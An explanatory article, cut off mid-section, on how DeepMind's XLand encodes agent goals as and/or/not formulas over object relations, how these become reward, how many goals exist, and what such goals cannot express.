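# Goals as logical formulas in DeepMind's XLand: and/or combinations of object relations as a goal language for trained agents

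## What is XLand, and what part do goals play in it?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained game-playing agents in 2021. It looks like a simple first-person video game in which players walk over platforms and ramps, pick up coloured objects and get in each other's way. A program generates both the maps and the goals, so XLand, unlike most video games, has no fixed objective. Each player's goal is a logical formula, such as "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or see the opponent". The formula determines when the player earns reward, and the neural network that controls the player also receives it as an input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the environment, the training method and the results.

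### Reinforcement learning

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; in XLand the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training adjusts the network so that actions that tend to precede high returns become more likely. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) defines the aim as a policy that maximises the expected cumulative reward.

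An XLand episode lasts 900 timesteps, about two minutes at normal speed, so the agent chooses an action seven or eight times a second. At each timestep, the player receives a reward of 1 if its goal holds and 0 if it does not. The return is therefore the number of timesteps during which the goal held, at most 900. During training, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away (about nine seconds) counts half as much as an immediate one. This discounting favours policies that reach the goal quickly.

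### Worlds, games, co-players and tasks

Four terms recur throughout the XLand literature, and they have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

A world is the starting layout of the terrain, objects and players, along with the gadget each player carries. The terrain is a rectangular grid of tiles at several heights, with ramps between levels and four walls around the edge. Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab), and they roll, fall and collide under simulated physics. There are up to three players, coloured blue, red and green, and each has one of two gadgets. The freezing gadget works only on objects and holds one still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, after which the target reappears where it began the episode.

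A game is a set of goals, one for each player. The goals may be identical, in which case the players do best by cooperating, or they may conflict. In the XLand version of hide and seek, one player's goal is to see its opponent, and the opponent's goal is not to be seen.

A co-player is any player other than the agent being trained or tested. Each co-player has its own policy. Stooke and colleagues used co-players that never move, co-players that act at random, and agents from earlier training runs.

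A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the policies of the co-players. This definition is broader than the usual one. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, defines a task as a goal added to an environment, and notes that one environment can have an unlimited number of tasks if the reward varies. The reward varies in XLand too, but changing the map or an opponent also creates a new task.

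### One task from start to finish

Stooke and colleagues give a simple example of a single-player game in which the goal is to be near a purple sphere. In XLand, "near" means at most one metre away, and the player is 1.65 metres tall. The sphere might start on a far platform, out of sight.

At the first timestep the agent receives the goal and an image of what lies in front of its player. The network outputs an action, such as a step forward and a slight turn to the left. The physics engine computes the next state of the world, and the simulator checks whether the goal holds in it. The sphere is more than a metre away, so the reward is 0. The cycle repeats while the agent explores. If the player comes within a metre of the sphere at timestep 301, the reward changes to 1, but no message appears and the episode continues. A player that stays beside the sphere until the end collects 600 points,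 while one that leaves after 100 timesteps and never returns collects 100.

The same goal can require very different behaviour in another world. If the sphere starts beside the player, the best policy is to stand still for two minutes and collect a total reward of 900. If the sphere starts on a slope, it will roll, and the player has to intercept it or stop it with the freezing gadget, if one is available.

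The best way to achieve a goal depends on the co-players as well as the world. For example, two players might share the goal "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere". In an open room with both spheres in view, the agent should go to the closer one. If walls hide the spheres along the way, it needs to remember where they were. If the co-player takes the purple sphere away, the yellow one becomes the better choice. If the co-player instead chases the agent with the tagging gadget, the agent may do best to stay out of sight, or to tag the co-player before fetching a sphere. The same formula defines which states of the world earn reward in all these cases, but not how to reach them, so a fairly small set of goals can produce many distinct challenges.

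### What the agent receives

At each timestep, the agent's network receives a colour image, 72 pixels high and 96 wide, from the player's point of view. It also receives the player's acceleration, whether the player is holding an object and, if so, how far away that object is and how much force acts on it. The last two inputs are the agent's previous action and its goal. The agent has no access to the simulator's record of where everything is.

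DeepMind's public announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), describes the goal as text, but the technical paper specifies that the network receives a grid of numbers encoding the formula, with no English words in it. This difference matters for any claim that these agents follow instructions, because they never had to learn a human language to find out what earned reward.

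The network outputs a setting for each of six controls: forward or back, left or right, two directions of looking, grab, and use gadget. Together, these settings allow 2,100 actions.

The agent's inputs include neither its co-players' goals nor its reward. If an opponent walks towards the purple sphere, its goal may involve the sphere or it may simply be passing, and the agent can judge only from the opponent's movements. The learning algorithm uses reward to adjust the network during training, but the policy never receives it as an input, in training or in tests. An agent that has put a cube in the right place therefore has to judge from the image whether its goal now holds.

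Stooke and colleagues describe an episode in which they placed an agent in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal was to have the black cube near the purple one, the yellow cube near the purple one, and the black and yellow cubes not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, which broke the last condition, and then spent dozens of seconds rearranging them. About 50 seconds in, it found a correct arrangement, turned to face the cubes, and stopped moving them.

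Because a single episode might be luck, Stooke and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes. They sorted the activity patterns into clusters and found that the cluster alone indicated whether the player was currently earning reward, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The policy receives no reward signal, so this information must come from the observations and the goal. The result does not prove that the agent acts on the information, but its behaviour with the cubes is what one would expect if it did.

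### Why the goal varies as well as the map

By 2021 reinforcement learning had produced agents that beat leading human players at Go and StarCraft II. Nearly all of them had learned a single game. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that mastered chess, shogi and Go, used the same learning method for all three but had to train separately on each. Some agents, such as those that played Capture the Flag, could handle maps and opponents that were absent from their training. Their objective, however, stayed the same throughout training and testing, and Stooke and colleagues warn that such an agent can fail catastrophically if the objective changes.

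An agent that always pursues one objective does not need to take the objective as an input, because training can build it into the network's weights. New maps test whether the agent can find its way and recognise objects in unfamiliar places, but not whether it can do something different in the same place. If the goal changes from one task to the next, a fixed habit no longer works. In the same room with the same yellow sphere, the agent may have to hold the sphere, avoid it, or keep it off the red floor, and it can only tell which by using the formula.

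DeepMind also described the problem as a shortage of data. For an agent meant to handle new tasks, each training task is in effect one data point, and people can design only a limited number of games by hand. Writing goals in a formal language avoids this limit, because a program can generate very large numbers of them and the simulator can score each one without human help.

Before XLand, researchers had spent years training agents that take a goal as input, but mostly in one environment at a time, and the goal was usually a position to reach or a picture of the desired outcome. XLand varied goals, maps and opponents together. The controls, the form of the observations, the physics and the way the gadgets work stayed the same, so any claim about the generality of these agents has to be read within those limits.

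### The scale of training, and what followed

DeepMind trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly from the best agent of the generation before. According to DeepMind, every agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. That came to 3.4 million distinct tasks and 200 billion timesteps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. Each agent ran on eight of Google's specialised processors and processed about 50,000 timesteps a second, so 200 billion would take around 46 days. The 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds allow 2.8 billion pairings, and each agent played at most about one in 800 of them.

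The main dates since then are these:

- July 2021: DeepMind announces XLand and publishes the technical paper.
- January 2023: *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces XLand 2.0 and a new agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), whose goals no longer contain "and" or "or". Unlike its predecessor, AdA receives its latest reward as an input.
- December 2023: Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, release a free two-dimensional version on a grid. DeepMind had not made XLand public, and a single training run of AdA took five weeks, beyond the means of most university groups.
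- March 2024: Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) presents SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language inside commercial video games.
- August 2026: Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, review 15 years of the company's research on games. Their account passes from StarCraft II to SIMA and its successor SIMA 2, with no mention of XLand.
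- September 2026: XLand-MiniGrid is still in use. In the version that *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent never receives its goal and has to work it out from what happens when it acts.

### "And", "or" and "not"

XLand's goals use three words from elementary logic, "and", "or" and "not". They apply to statements that are either true or false, and their meanings are close to the everyday ones but stricter.

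A museum might offer free entry if the visitor is under 18, or if the visitor is a student and it is not a weekend. This rule contains three basic statements: "the visitor is under 18", "the visitor is a student" and "it is a weekend". "Not" reverses a statement, so "it is not a weekend" is true on a Tuesday and false on a Saturday. "And" requires both of its parts to be true, so a 30-year-old student gets in free on a Tuesday but pays on a Saturday. "Or" requires at least one of its parts to be true, so a 16-year-old student also gets in free on a Tuesday, when both parts are true.

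The way the statements are grouped also matters. If the museum changed its rule to "the visitor is under 18 or a student, and it is not a weekend", the three basic statements would be the same, but a 10-year-old would now have to pay on Saturday.

An XLand goal is a logical formula that combines statements about the simulated world using "and" and "or". For example, "Hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or see the opponent" gives a player two ways to earn reward. The first requires two conditions to be true at the same moment, and the second requires only one. A player that holds the sphere far from the cube, with no opponent in view, earns nothing. When an opponent comes into view, the formula becomes true and the reward is 1, whatever the player is holding.

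## How is an XLand goal written and turned into reward?

The goal "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or see the opponent" contains three basic statements about the simulated world: hold(me, purple sphere), near(me, yellow cube) and see(me, opponent). Stooke and colleagues call each such statement an atomic predicate, or atom. An atom consists of one relation and two entities, and its value is 1 in states of the simulation where it is true and 0 where it is false.

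"Me" is the player who has the goal. "Opponent" means any co-player, even one who has the same goal and is effectively a partner. In a three-player task, near(purple sphere, opponent) is therefore true when either co-player is close to the sphere.

### The four relations

Every atom uses one of four relations: near, see, on or hold. The simulator computes them from the positions and shapes of things, and its tests sometimes differ from the words' everyday meanings.

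The one-metre limit for near(a, b) applies to the gap between the surfaces of a and b. To save computation, the simulator estimates this gap. It finds the point on each body closest to the other body's centre of mass and takes the midpoint between these two points. It then finds the point on each body closest to that midpoint and measures the distance between those two points. Because the test uses surfaces, a large object counts as near at a greater distance from its centre than a small one does.

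If a is a player, the atom see(a, b) is true when b would appear in that player's field of view. If a is an object, the atom is true when nothing blocks the straight line between the two centres of mass. Objects have no front or back, so see(purple cube, me) is true for a player who faces away from the cube with nothing between them, although see(me, purple cube) is false.

In On(a, b), a is a player or an object and b is a floor colour. The relation is true when a touches the upper surface of a floor of that colour, so it is false for a sphere in mid-air.

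Hold(a, b) is true while player a grips object b with the beam players use for carrying. Two players can hold the same object at once, which matters in one of the games below.

### The 212 atoms

Stooke and colleagues print a full list of the atoms in their version of XLand. It covers two player references ("me" and "opponent"), nine objects and six colours of floor:

| Relation | Combinations | Atoms |
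|---|---|---|
| hold | 2 players × 9 objects | 18 |
| near | 36 pairs of objects, and 2 players × 9 objects | 54 |
| see | 36 pairs of objects, 18 of a player seeing an object, 18 of an object seeing a player, and 2 of one player seeing another | 74 |
| on | 9 objects and 2 players × 6 floor colours | 66 |
| Total | | 212 |

The list contains only one of `near(a, b)` and `near(b, a)` because they always have the same value. The same applies to `see(a, b)` and `see(b, a)` when both entities are objects.

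The paper's list of atoms uses six floor colours: blue, brown, grey, olive, orange and white. The prose mentions five, but that would give only 201 atoms. Red is missing from the list, although several of the paper's examples use a red floor. The list also has no atom for two players being near each other, and none that involves a slab, although every test world contains three slabs. Stooke and colleagues present the list as the current state of the system, and more relations and entities could be added.

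### From atoms to options

An option is one or more atoms, each plain or negated, joined by "and". The three-cube goal from the previous section is a single option: near(black cube, purple cube) and near(yellow cube, purple cube) and not(near(black cube, yellow cube)).

Goals of this kind long predate XLand. They come from classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a desired one. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, use the example of the blocks world, a standard test problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. A fact there is a predicate applied to objects, such as on(a, b). A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and it satisfies the goal when it includes every goal fact. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition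 Models for Bilevel Planning*, write goals for simulated robots in the same form. One of their example goals requires two facts to be true in the final state, that one object is on a second and that the second is on a third.

A planning goal of this type corresponds to one XLand option without negated atoms. XLand adds negation and alternatives, and it also rewards the player differently. In Fern and colleagues' scheme, the planner receives a penalty for each action until it reaches a goal state, which ends the problem. An XLand episode continues after the player reaches its goal, so the player also has to keep the goal true.

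### From options to reward

A goal joins its options with "or". Stooke and colleagues give an example with two options:

- Option 1: hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)
- Option 2: near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

The same atom may occur in more than one option, as near(me, yellow sphere) does here.

The simulator turns the formula into a number at each timestep. If φᵢⱼ(s) is the value in state s of the j-th item of option i (an atom or a negated atom), the reward is:

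**r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ] = min( Σᵢ Πⱼ φᵢⱼ(s), 1 )**

The two expressions always give the same result. In the left expression, the minimum over an option's items is 1 only if all of them are 1, which means "and". The maximum over the options is 1 if at least one of them is 1, which means "or". The right expression multiplies each option's items, and the product is also 1 only if every item is 1. It then adds these products to count the options that currently hold. This count can exceed 1, so the outer minimum caps it at 1.

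The table shows the example goal in five successive states. Hold P stands for hold(me, purple sphere), near Y for near(me, yellow sphere), see O for see(me, opponent), and O holds Y for hold(opponent, yellow sphere).

| State | Hold P | Near Y | See O | O holds Y | Option 1 | Option 2 | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The player carries the purple sphere, far from the yellow one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
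| 2. It comes within a metre of the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The opponent comes into view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4. The player drops the purple sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. The opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player earns 3 points over the five states. In state 3 both options hold, but the reward is still 1. Satisfying both helps in state 4, when the player drops the purple sphere. Option 1 then fails, but option 2 keeps the reward at 1. In state 5 the player loses its reward because the opponent has made a negated atom false.

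### Disjunctive normal form

Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A normal form is a standard shape into which one can rewrite other formulas. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Disjunctive normal form* defines this one as a disjunction (an "or") of conjunctions ("ands") in which each item is either a variable or its negation. In XLand, the variables are the atoms.

Many natural goals do not have this shape at first. "See the opponent, and be near the yellow cube or the purple cube" has an "or" inside an "and". However, any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in DNF, and there is a mechanical way to find it:

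1. List every combination of true and false for the atoms. Three atoms have eight combinations.
2. Mark the combinations that make the formula true. In the example there are three. The player sees the opponent in all of them, and is near both cubes, only the yellow one, or only the purple one.
3. Write one option for each marked combination, with a plain atom where the combination has "true" and a negated atom where it has "false".
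4. Join the options with "or".

The result is true in exactly the marked combinations, so it is equivalent to the original formula. If a formula is never true, step 2 marks nothing, and the formula can be written as an atom joined by "and" to its own negation.

In the example, the method produces three options of three atoms each. A shorter version has two options of two atoms each: see the opponent and be near the yellow cube, or see the opponent and be near the purple cube. Both versions are in DNF and define the same reward. A formula's DNF is generally not unique (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Boolean functions, normal forms of*).

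Every formula has a DNF, but the DNF can be longer than the original formula. For example, a goal that requires three separate either-or choices at once, each between two different atoms, becomes eight options, one for each way of making the choices.

### The limits on size

Stooke and colleagues kept DeepMind's goals short so that a person could understand the test games quickly. They allowed at most three options per goal, three atoms per option, and six distinct atoms across all the goals of a game. The program that generated the games used the same limits, which excluded many formulas, including the eight-option goal above.

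Not all of the 42 hand-designed test tasks stay within these limits. In one, two players cooperate to bring five particular objects near each other. Three "near" atoms can link at most four objects, so this goal needs an option with more than three atoms.

### Four games as formulas

Hide and seek is the shortest of the well-known games that Stooke and colleagues wrote in this language. Each goal has one option with one atom:

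- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

"Me" refers to a different player in each line, so both atoms describe whether the seeker sees the hider. Exactly one player earns reward at every timestep, and the two players' returns always add up to 900. The formula does not require the hider to be behind an object, so a hider standing just behind the seeker's back earns as much as one hidden in a distant corner.

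Capture the cube is a version of capture the flag with a single cube as the flag:

- Blue player: on(black cube, blue floor) and not(on(black cube, red floor))
- Red player: on(black cube, red floor) and not(on(black cube, blue floor))

While a player carries the cube through the air, neither goal holds. The negated atoms matter only if the cube touches both floors at once. In that position neither player earns reward, but both would if the goals lacked those atoms. A player earns reward for as long as the cube stays in the right place, no matter who put it there, so a blue player who brings the cube home has to guard it.

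The third game, XRPS, is modelled on rock-paper-scissors. Both players have the same goal, with three options:

- Rock: hold(me, yellow sphere) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere)) and not(hold(opponent, purple sphere))
- Paper: hold(me, purple sphere) and not(hold(opponent, purple sphere)) and not(hold(opponent, black sphere))
- Scissors: hold(me, black sphere) and not(hold(opponent, black sphere)) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

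If one player holds the yellow sphere and the other the purple one, only the player with the purple sphere earns reward, as paper beats rock. Similarly, black beats purple and yellow beats black. If both hold the same colour, neither earns anything. This rule is necessary even when there is only one sphere of each colour, because two players can hold the same object. Each player can watch what the other picks up and switch to the sphere that beats it, whereas in ordinary rock-paper-scissors both choose once, at the same time. The game uses three options, three atoms per option and six distinct atoms, which is the maximum for each.

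Stooke and colleagues class all three games as fully competitive, since no state rewards both players. They also wrote a game with mixed motives, based on Chicken, a standard example from game theory. In Chicken, two players who both cooperate get 1 point each. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player 1, and if both defect, neither gets anything. Because an XLand goal cannot give 2 points for one timestep, the XLand version gives each player one option for cooperating and two for defecting. Both defecting options require the player to see the yellow pyramid while the opponent does not, so the two players can never both satisfy a defecting option at the same time. The cooperative option requires the opponent to see the pyramid.

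Because the sum is capped, a defector earns only 1 even when both of its options hold. The second option can make the reward easier to get but not larger, so the XLand game only loosely reproduces the payoffs of Chicken.

### How many goals are there?

Stooke and colleagues estimate that the language contains more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games, assuming three options per goal, three atoms per option and about 200 atomic predicates.

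A goal has nine places to fill, each with one of 200 predicates, so there are 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, ways to write one. Many of these define the same reward. Changing the order of the options makes no difference, and "see the purple sphere or do not see it" is equivalent to "hold the yellow cube or do not hold it" because both are always true.

Counting the distinct rewards exactly is hard, so Stooke and colleagues prove a lower bound by counting only goals in which no atom occurs twice. If two such goals differ, one has an option that the other lacks. Every option of the other goal contains at least one condition that this option does not guarantee. Since no atom occurs twice, all of these conditions can fail together in a state where the first option holds. In that state one goal earns reward and the other does not, so their rewards are distinct.

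With 200 atoms, the bound allows 1,254,890 choices of three atoms for one option. Each atom can be plain or negated, so each choice has eight versions, which makes about 10 million possible options. The other two options have slightly fewer atoms to draw on, which leaves about 9.6 million and 9.1 million possibilities. Multiplying the three numbers and dividing by six, because the order of the options doesn't matter, gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ goals. Squaring this and halving it, because the order of the players doesn't matter either, gives about 10⁴⁰ two-player games.

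These results are larger than the published ones, and the difference depends on what "200 atomic predicates" means. The theorem counts an atom and its negation as two predicates, so 200 predicates could mean only 100 atoms:

| Meaning of "200 atomic predicates" | Goals, at least | Two-player games, at least | Two-player games, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms and their negations | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
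| 200 atoms and their negations | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴² |

The printed list has 212 atoms before negation, so the second row applies, and both published estimates are correct and rather conservative. With only 100 atoms, the published figure of more than 10³⁷ games would exceed the theorem's upper bound.

The theorem appears twice in the paper, and the versions differ. The appendix version raises each factor of the lower bound to an extra power, which would put the lower bound far above the upper bound. This extra exponent is a misprint, since the proof that follows derives the formula without it. The figures in the table do not use it either.

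The proof also assumes that any combination of atoms can be true at once, which is not quite true in a physical world. For example, a cube can touch two floor colours only where they meet. But even if no object or player could ever touch two floor colours at once, that would rule out only 165 of the 22,366 possible pairs of atoms.

The limit of six distinct atoms per game matters much more. The lower bound counts goals with nine different atoms each, which no game within the size limits can contain. Six atoms can form 232 options of up to three atoms, and those options can form about 2.1 million goals of up to three options. There are about 117 billion ways to choose six atoms from 212. With one goal for each player, this allows at most about 5 × 10²³ two-player games. That is a tiny fraction of the published 10³⁷, but still far more than the roughly 700,000 games each agent played.

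## What can these goals not express?

Even a very large set of goals may not include the one a designer wants. Some aims need a longer formula than XLand allows. Others can't be written as a formula of any length, because the value of an XLand goal at each moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment. Even a goal that can be expressed can still reward behaviour its designer did not want.

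*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between a goal language's syntax, which is its rules for building expressions, and its semantics, which is what those expressions mean. For a reward-based goal, the meaning is an ordering of behaviours from better to worse. Longer formulas would get round XLand's size limits, which restrict the syntax. They would not help with the dependence on single moments, because that restricts what the formulas can mean.

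### Aims that need too many options

The limits are three options per goal, three atoms per option and six distinct atoms per game. Let A, B and C be three atoms, such as near(me, purple cube), near(me, yellow cube) and near(me, black cube). "Exactly one of the three is true" just fits:

- A and not B and not C
- B and not A and not C
- C and not A and not B

"An odd number of the three are true" does not fit. All three may now be true together, which adds a fourth option:

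- A and B and C

The goal cannot be written with only three options. If an option left out one of the atoms, changing that atom would not affect whether the option was true. But the change would switch the number of true atoms between odd and even, so the option would accept a state that the goal should reject. Each option must therefore mention all three atoms, so it covers only one of the four combinations that satisfy the goal.

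A more ordinary request has the same problem. "(A or B) and (C or D)" might mean being near either of two cubes while seeing either of two spheres. It expands like a product of two brackets in algebra:

- A and C
- A and D
- B and C
- B and D

Four is again the minimum. Take the states in which exactly one atom of each pair is true, and suppose that a single option held both when A and C are true and when B and C are true. It could not mention A or B, since each is true in one of these states and false in the other. It would then also hold when A and B are both false, where the goal fails. The argument works for any number of pairs, so an "and" of n two-way choices needs 2ⁿ options:

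| Two-way choices | Atoms in the original formula | Options in DNF | Atoms written out in DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 10,240 |

Every formula has a DNF, but many have none within XLand's limits. With three atoms, three options are enough to express all but ten of the 254 distinct conditions that are neither always true nor always false. With six atoms, the limits admit at most 2.1 million of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ distinct conditions, or one in nine trillion. Most of the excluded conditions are arbitrary lists of combinations that nobody would want as a goal, but some, like the one about cubes and spheres, are easy to say in a short English sentence.

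The limits on goal length can also prevent a designer from giving one player the exact opposite of another player's goal. "(A and B) or (C and D)" has two options, but its opposite, "(not A or not B) and (not C or not D)", has four when written as a list of options, which can be too long. Hide and seek avoids this problem because the seeker's goal is a single atom.

A designer could relax the limits somewhat, because the network receives its goal as a six-by-six grid with room for six options. Both four-option goals above would fit, but a goal with three two-way choices would not, because it needs eight options. The designer could also program a new atom, such as "near the purple or the yellow cube", to turn a two-way choice into one item. The agent would then have to learn what the new atom means.

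### Order, deadlines and "without ever"

The formula's value depends only on the current state of the simulation. If two players arrive at the same state by different routes, they receive the same reward there. This rules out several everyday kinds of instruction:

| Aim | Closest XLand goal | What the goal actually rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cube, then to the sphere | Near the cube and near the sphere | Being near both at once |
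| Reach the sphere within 30 seconds | Near the sphere | Being near it at any time, including the last second |
| Touch the cube once and then leave | Near the cube | Staying beside it |
| Reach the sphere without ever crossing the orange floor | Near the sphere and not on the orange floor | Being near the sphere while off the orange floor |

The formula in the last row is close to the intention, but it can reward the player more for taking the forbidden route. If a direct route to the sphere crosses the orange floor and takes 50 timesteps, while a detour takes 200, the direct route earns 850 points over the episode and the detour earns 700. Crossing the floor loses no points, since the player is not yet near the sphere and would earn nothing at that point anyway. Temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", can state such aims directly.

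The only temporal aim an XLand goal gives an agent is to keep a condition true, which follows from reward adding up over time. With the training discount, a condition that holds for one timestep earns 1 point, while one that holds from now on earns a discounted total of nearly 100. The discount also rewards speed, but it sets no deadline after which success earns nothing. A goal also can't require the condition to hold continuously, since without discounting, 300 scattered timesteps earn as much as 300 in a row.

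### What is known about the limits of reward

Much of reinforcement learning relies on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. XLand's reward is a narrow case that depends on the state alone and is always 0 or 1. So if no Markov reward can capture a task in some environment, no XLand formula for that environment can either.

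Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who knows which behaviour she wants and has to convey it to a learner through reward. They define her task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they prove that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the player's position. The four acceptable policies are always going north, always south, always east and always west, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

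A smaller example shows why. Bob alternates between two rooms and has two actions in each. Alice wants him to use one action in the first room and the other in the second, but does not mind which way round:

1. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, each action must be optimal in the first room, because one acceptable policy uses the first action there and the other uses the second.
2. The same holds in the second room.
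3. Bob can then combine any optimal action in one room with any optimal action in the other, including the same action in both.

Alice's condition links choices made at different times, but the reward scores each choice separately. The policies she wanted to exclude are therefore optimal too.

Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are tiny, so we can infer little about XLand from the exact shares.

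Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. XLand uses the same goal formula in many worlds, so a designer who has checked a formula in one world cannot assume that it expresses the same task in another.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied with exact conditions under which Markov reward is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth concerns time. If u is the value of a history, and the same event t comes before either of two histories A and B, then:

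**u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]**

Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the event but not on what follows it. An event can therefore weaken or erase a preference between two continuations, but cannot create or reverse one.

"Go to the cube, then to the sphere" breaks this condition. Let A be going to the sphere, B standing still and t going to the cube. Without t, neither A nor B completes the task, so their values are equal and the bracket is 0. After t, A completes the task and B does not, so the left side is positive. No value of γ(t) turns 0 into a positive number. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-room example breaks the same condition.

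A "without ever" condition is easier to add. Setting the discount γ(t) to 0 when the player crosses the forbidden floor stops all later reward from counting, which has the same effect as ending the episode. XLand does neither, since its episodes always last 900 timesteps and its discount stays the same whatever happens.

The usual remedy for tasks that depend on order is to add the missing history to the state. Bowling and colleagues note that this resolves the two-room case. An XLand simulator could record that the player has visited the cube, and a new atom could represent that fact. The goal would then be an ordinary option: "has visited the cube" and near(me, sphere). The camera image would not show the record, so the agent would have to remember its visit. The production rules of XLand 2.0 can instead leave a visible record by replacing one object with another.

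Whether these results refute the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as the state. If the state can include any relevant history, the ordering problem disappears, but the designer has to know in advance which history matters. XLand's designers fixed a list of 212 atoms, none of which refers to the past. Abel and Ho compare goal languages and rank logical conditions on states, as used in classical planning, equal to Markov reward. They rank temporal logic and programs that compute reward above both.

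Some aims are hard to express for reasons other than the order of events. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A modal aim in XLand would be to stay in places from which the player can still return to its starting point. For each class, the paper derives the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward can express a task, and finds that such a reward cannot express most tasks in the class.

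### "Every", "nearer" and "better"

XLand goals have no quantifiers, the logical terms for "some" and "every". When few objects are involved, a designer can list them instead. "Some cube is near me" becomes three options, one for each colour, and "every cube is on the blue floor" becomes one option with three atoms. But "every object is on the blue floor" needs nine atoms, which is too many for one option.

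"Opponent" means "at least one co-player", so a plain atom cannot require something of both co-players at once. Negating the atom changes the meaning to "no co-player". The three-player version of Tag Fiesta, a hand-written test task, is described as rewarding the agent when any one co-player touches no floor. But under the published definition, a series of negated "on" atoms would require both co-players to be off the floor at the same time. Either the description is imprecise or the simulator checks the co-players separately in this task.

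These goals also cannot express degrees, so a designer can ask for a player to be near the sphere but not as near as possible. A player 1.1 metres away earns the same reward as one on the far side of the map, and moving closer than one metre brings no further reward.

Finally, a goal cannot make one option worth more than another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes a related limit on reward in general.

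A 2024 paper argues that a reward function can encode a goal only if its outcomes are comparable and commensurable, meaning that any two can be ranked and measured on a common scale. XLand's "or" is even more restrictive, because it treats all of a goal's options as exactly equal.

Stooke and colleagues worked around this in Chicken by giving defection, the more valuable choice, two options to cooperation's one. Both players have this goal:

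- Cooperate: see(opponent, yellow pyramid) and see(yellow cube, yellow sphere) and not(see(black pyramid, purple pyramid))
- Defect, first way: see(me, yellow pyramid) and see(black cube, black sphere) and not(see(opponent, yellow pyramid))
- Defect, second way: see(me, yellow pyramid) and see(purple cube, purple sphere) and not(see(opponent, yellow pyramid))

The six atoms have 64 combinations of true and false. The cooperative option holds in 8 of them. Each of the two defecting options also holds in 8, but both hold in 4, so at least one holds in 12. If all combinations were equally likely, defecting would therefore earn reward one and a half times as often as cooperating, not twice as often. This advantage shrinks with skill, because a player that can arrange the objects and keep them in place earns 1 point per timestep from any option.

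Stooke and colleagues found that copies of the same agent cooperated more with each other as training went on. Defecting never earned an agent double the reward in XLand, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would behave if it did.

### Stop Rolling: the condition and the intention

One of the hand-written test tasks, Stop Rolling, takes place on a large slope with a purple sphere at the top and a red floor at the bottom. The agent has to keep the sphere off the red floor without holding it. As a formula, the goal has one option with two negated atoms:

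- not(on(purple sphere, red floor)) and not(hold(me, purple sphere))

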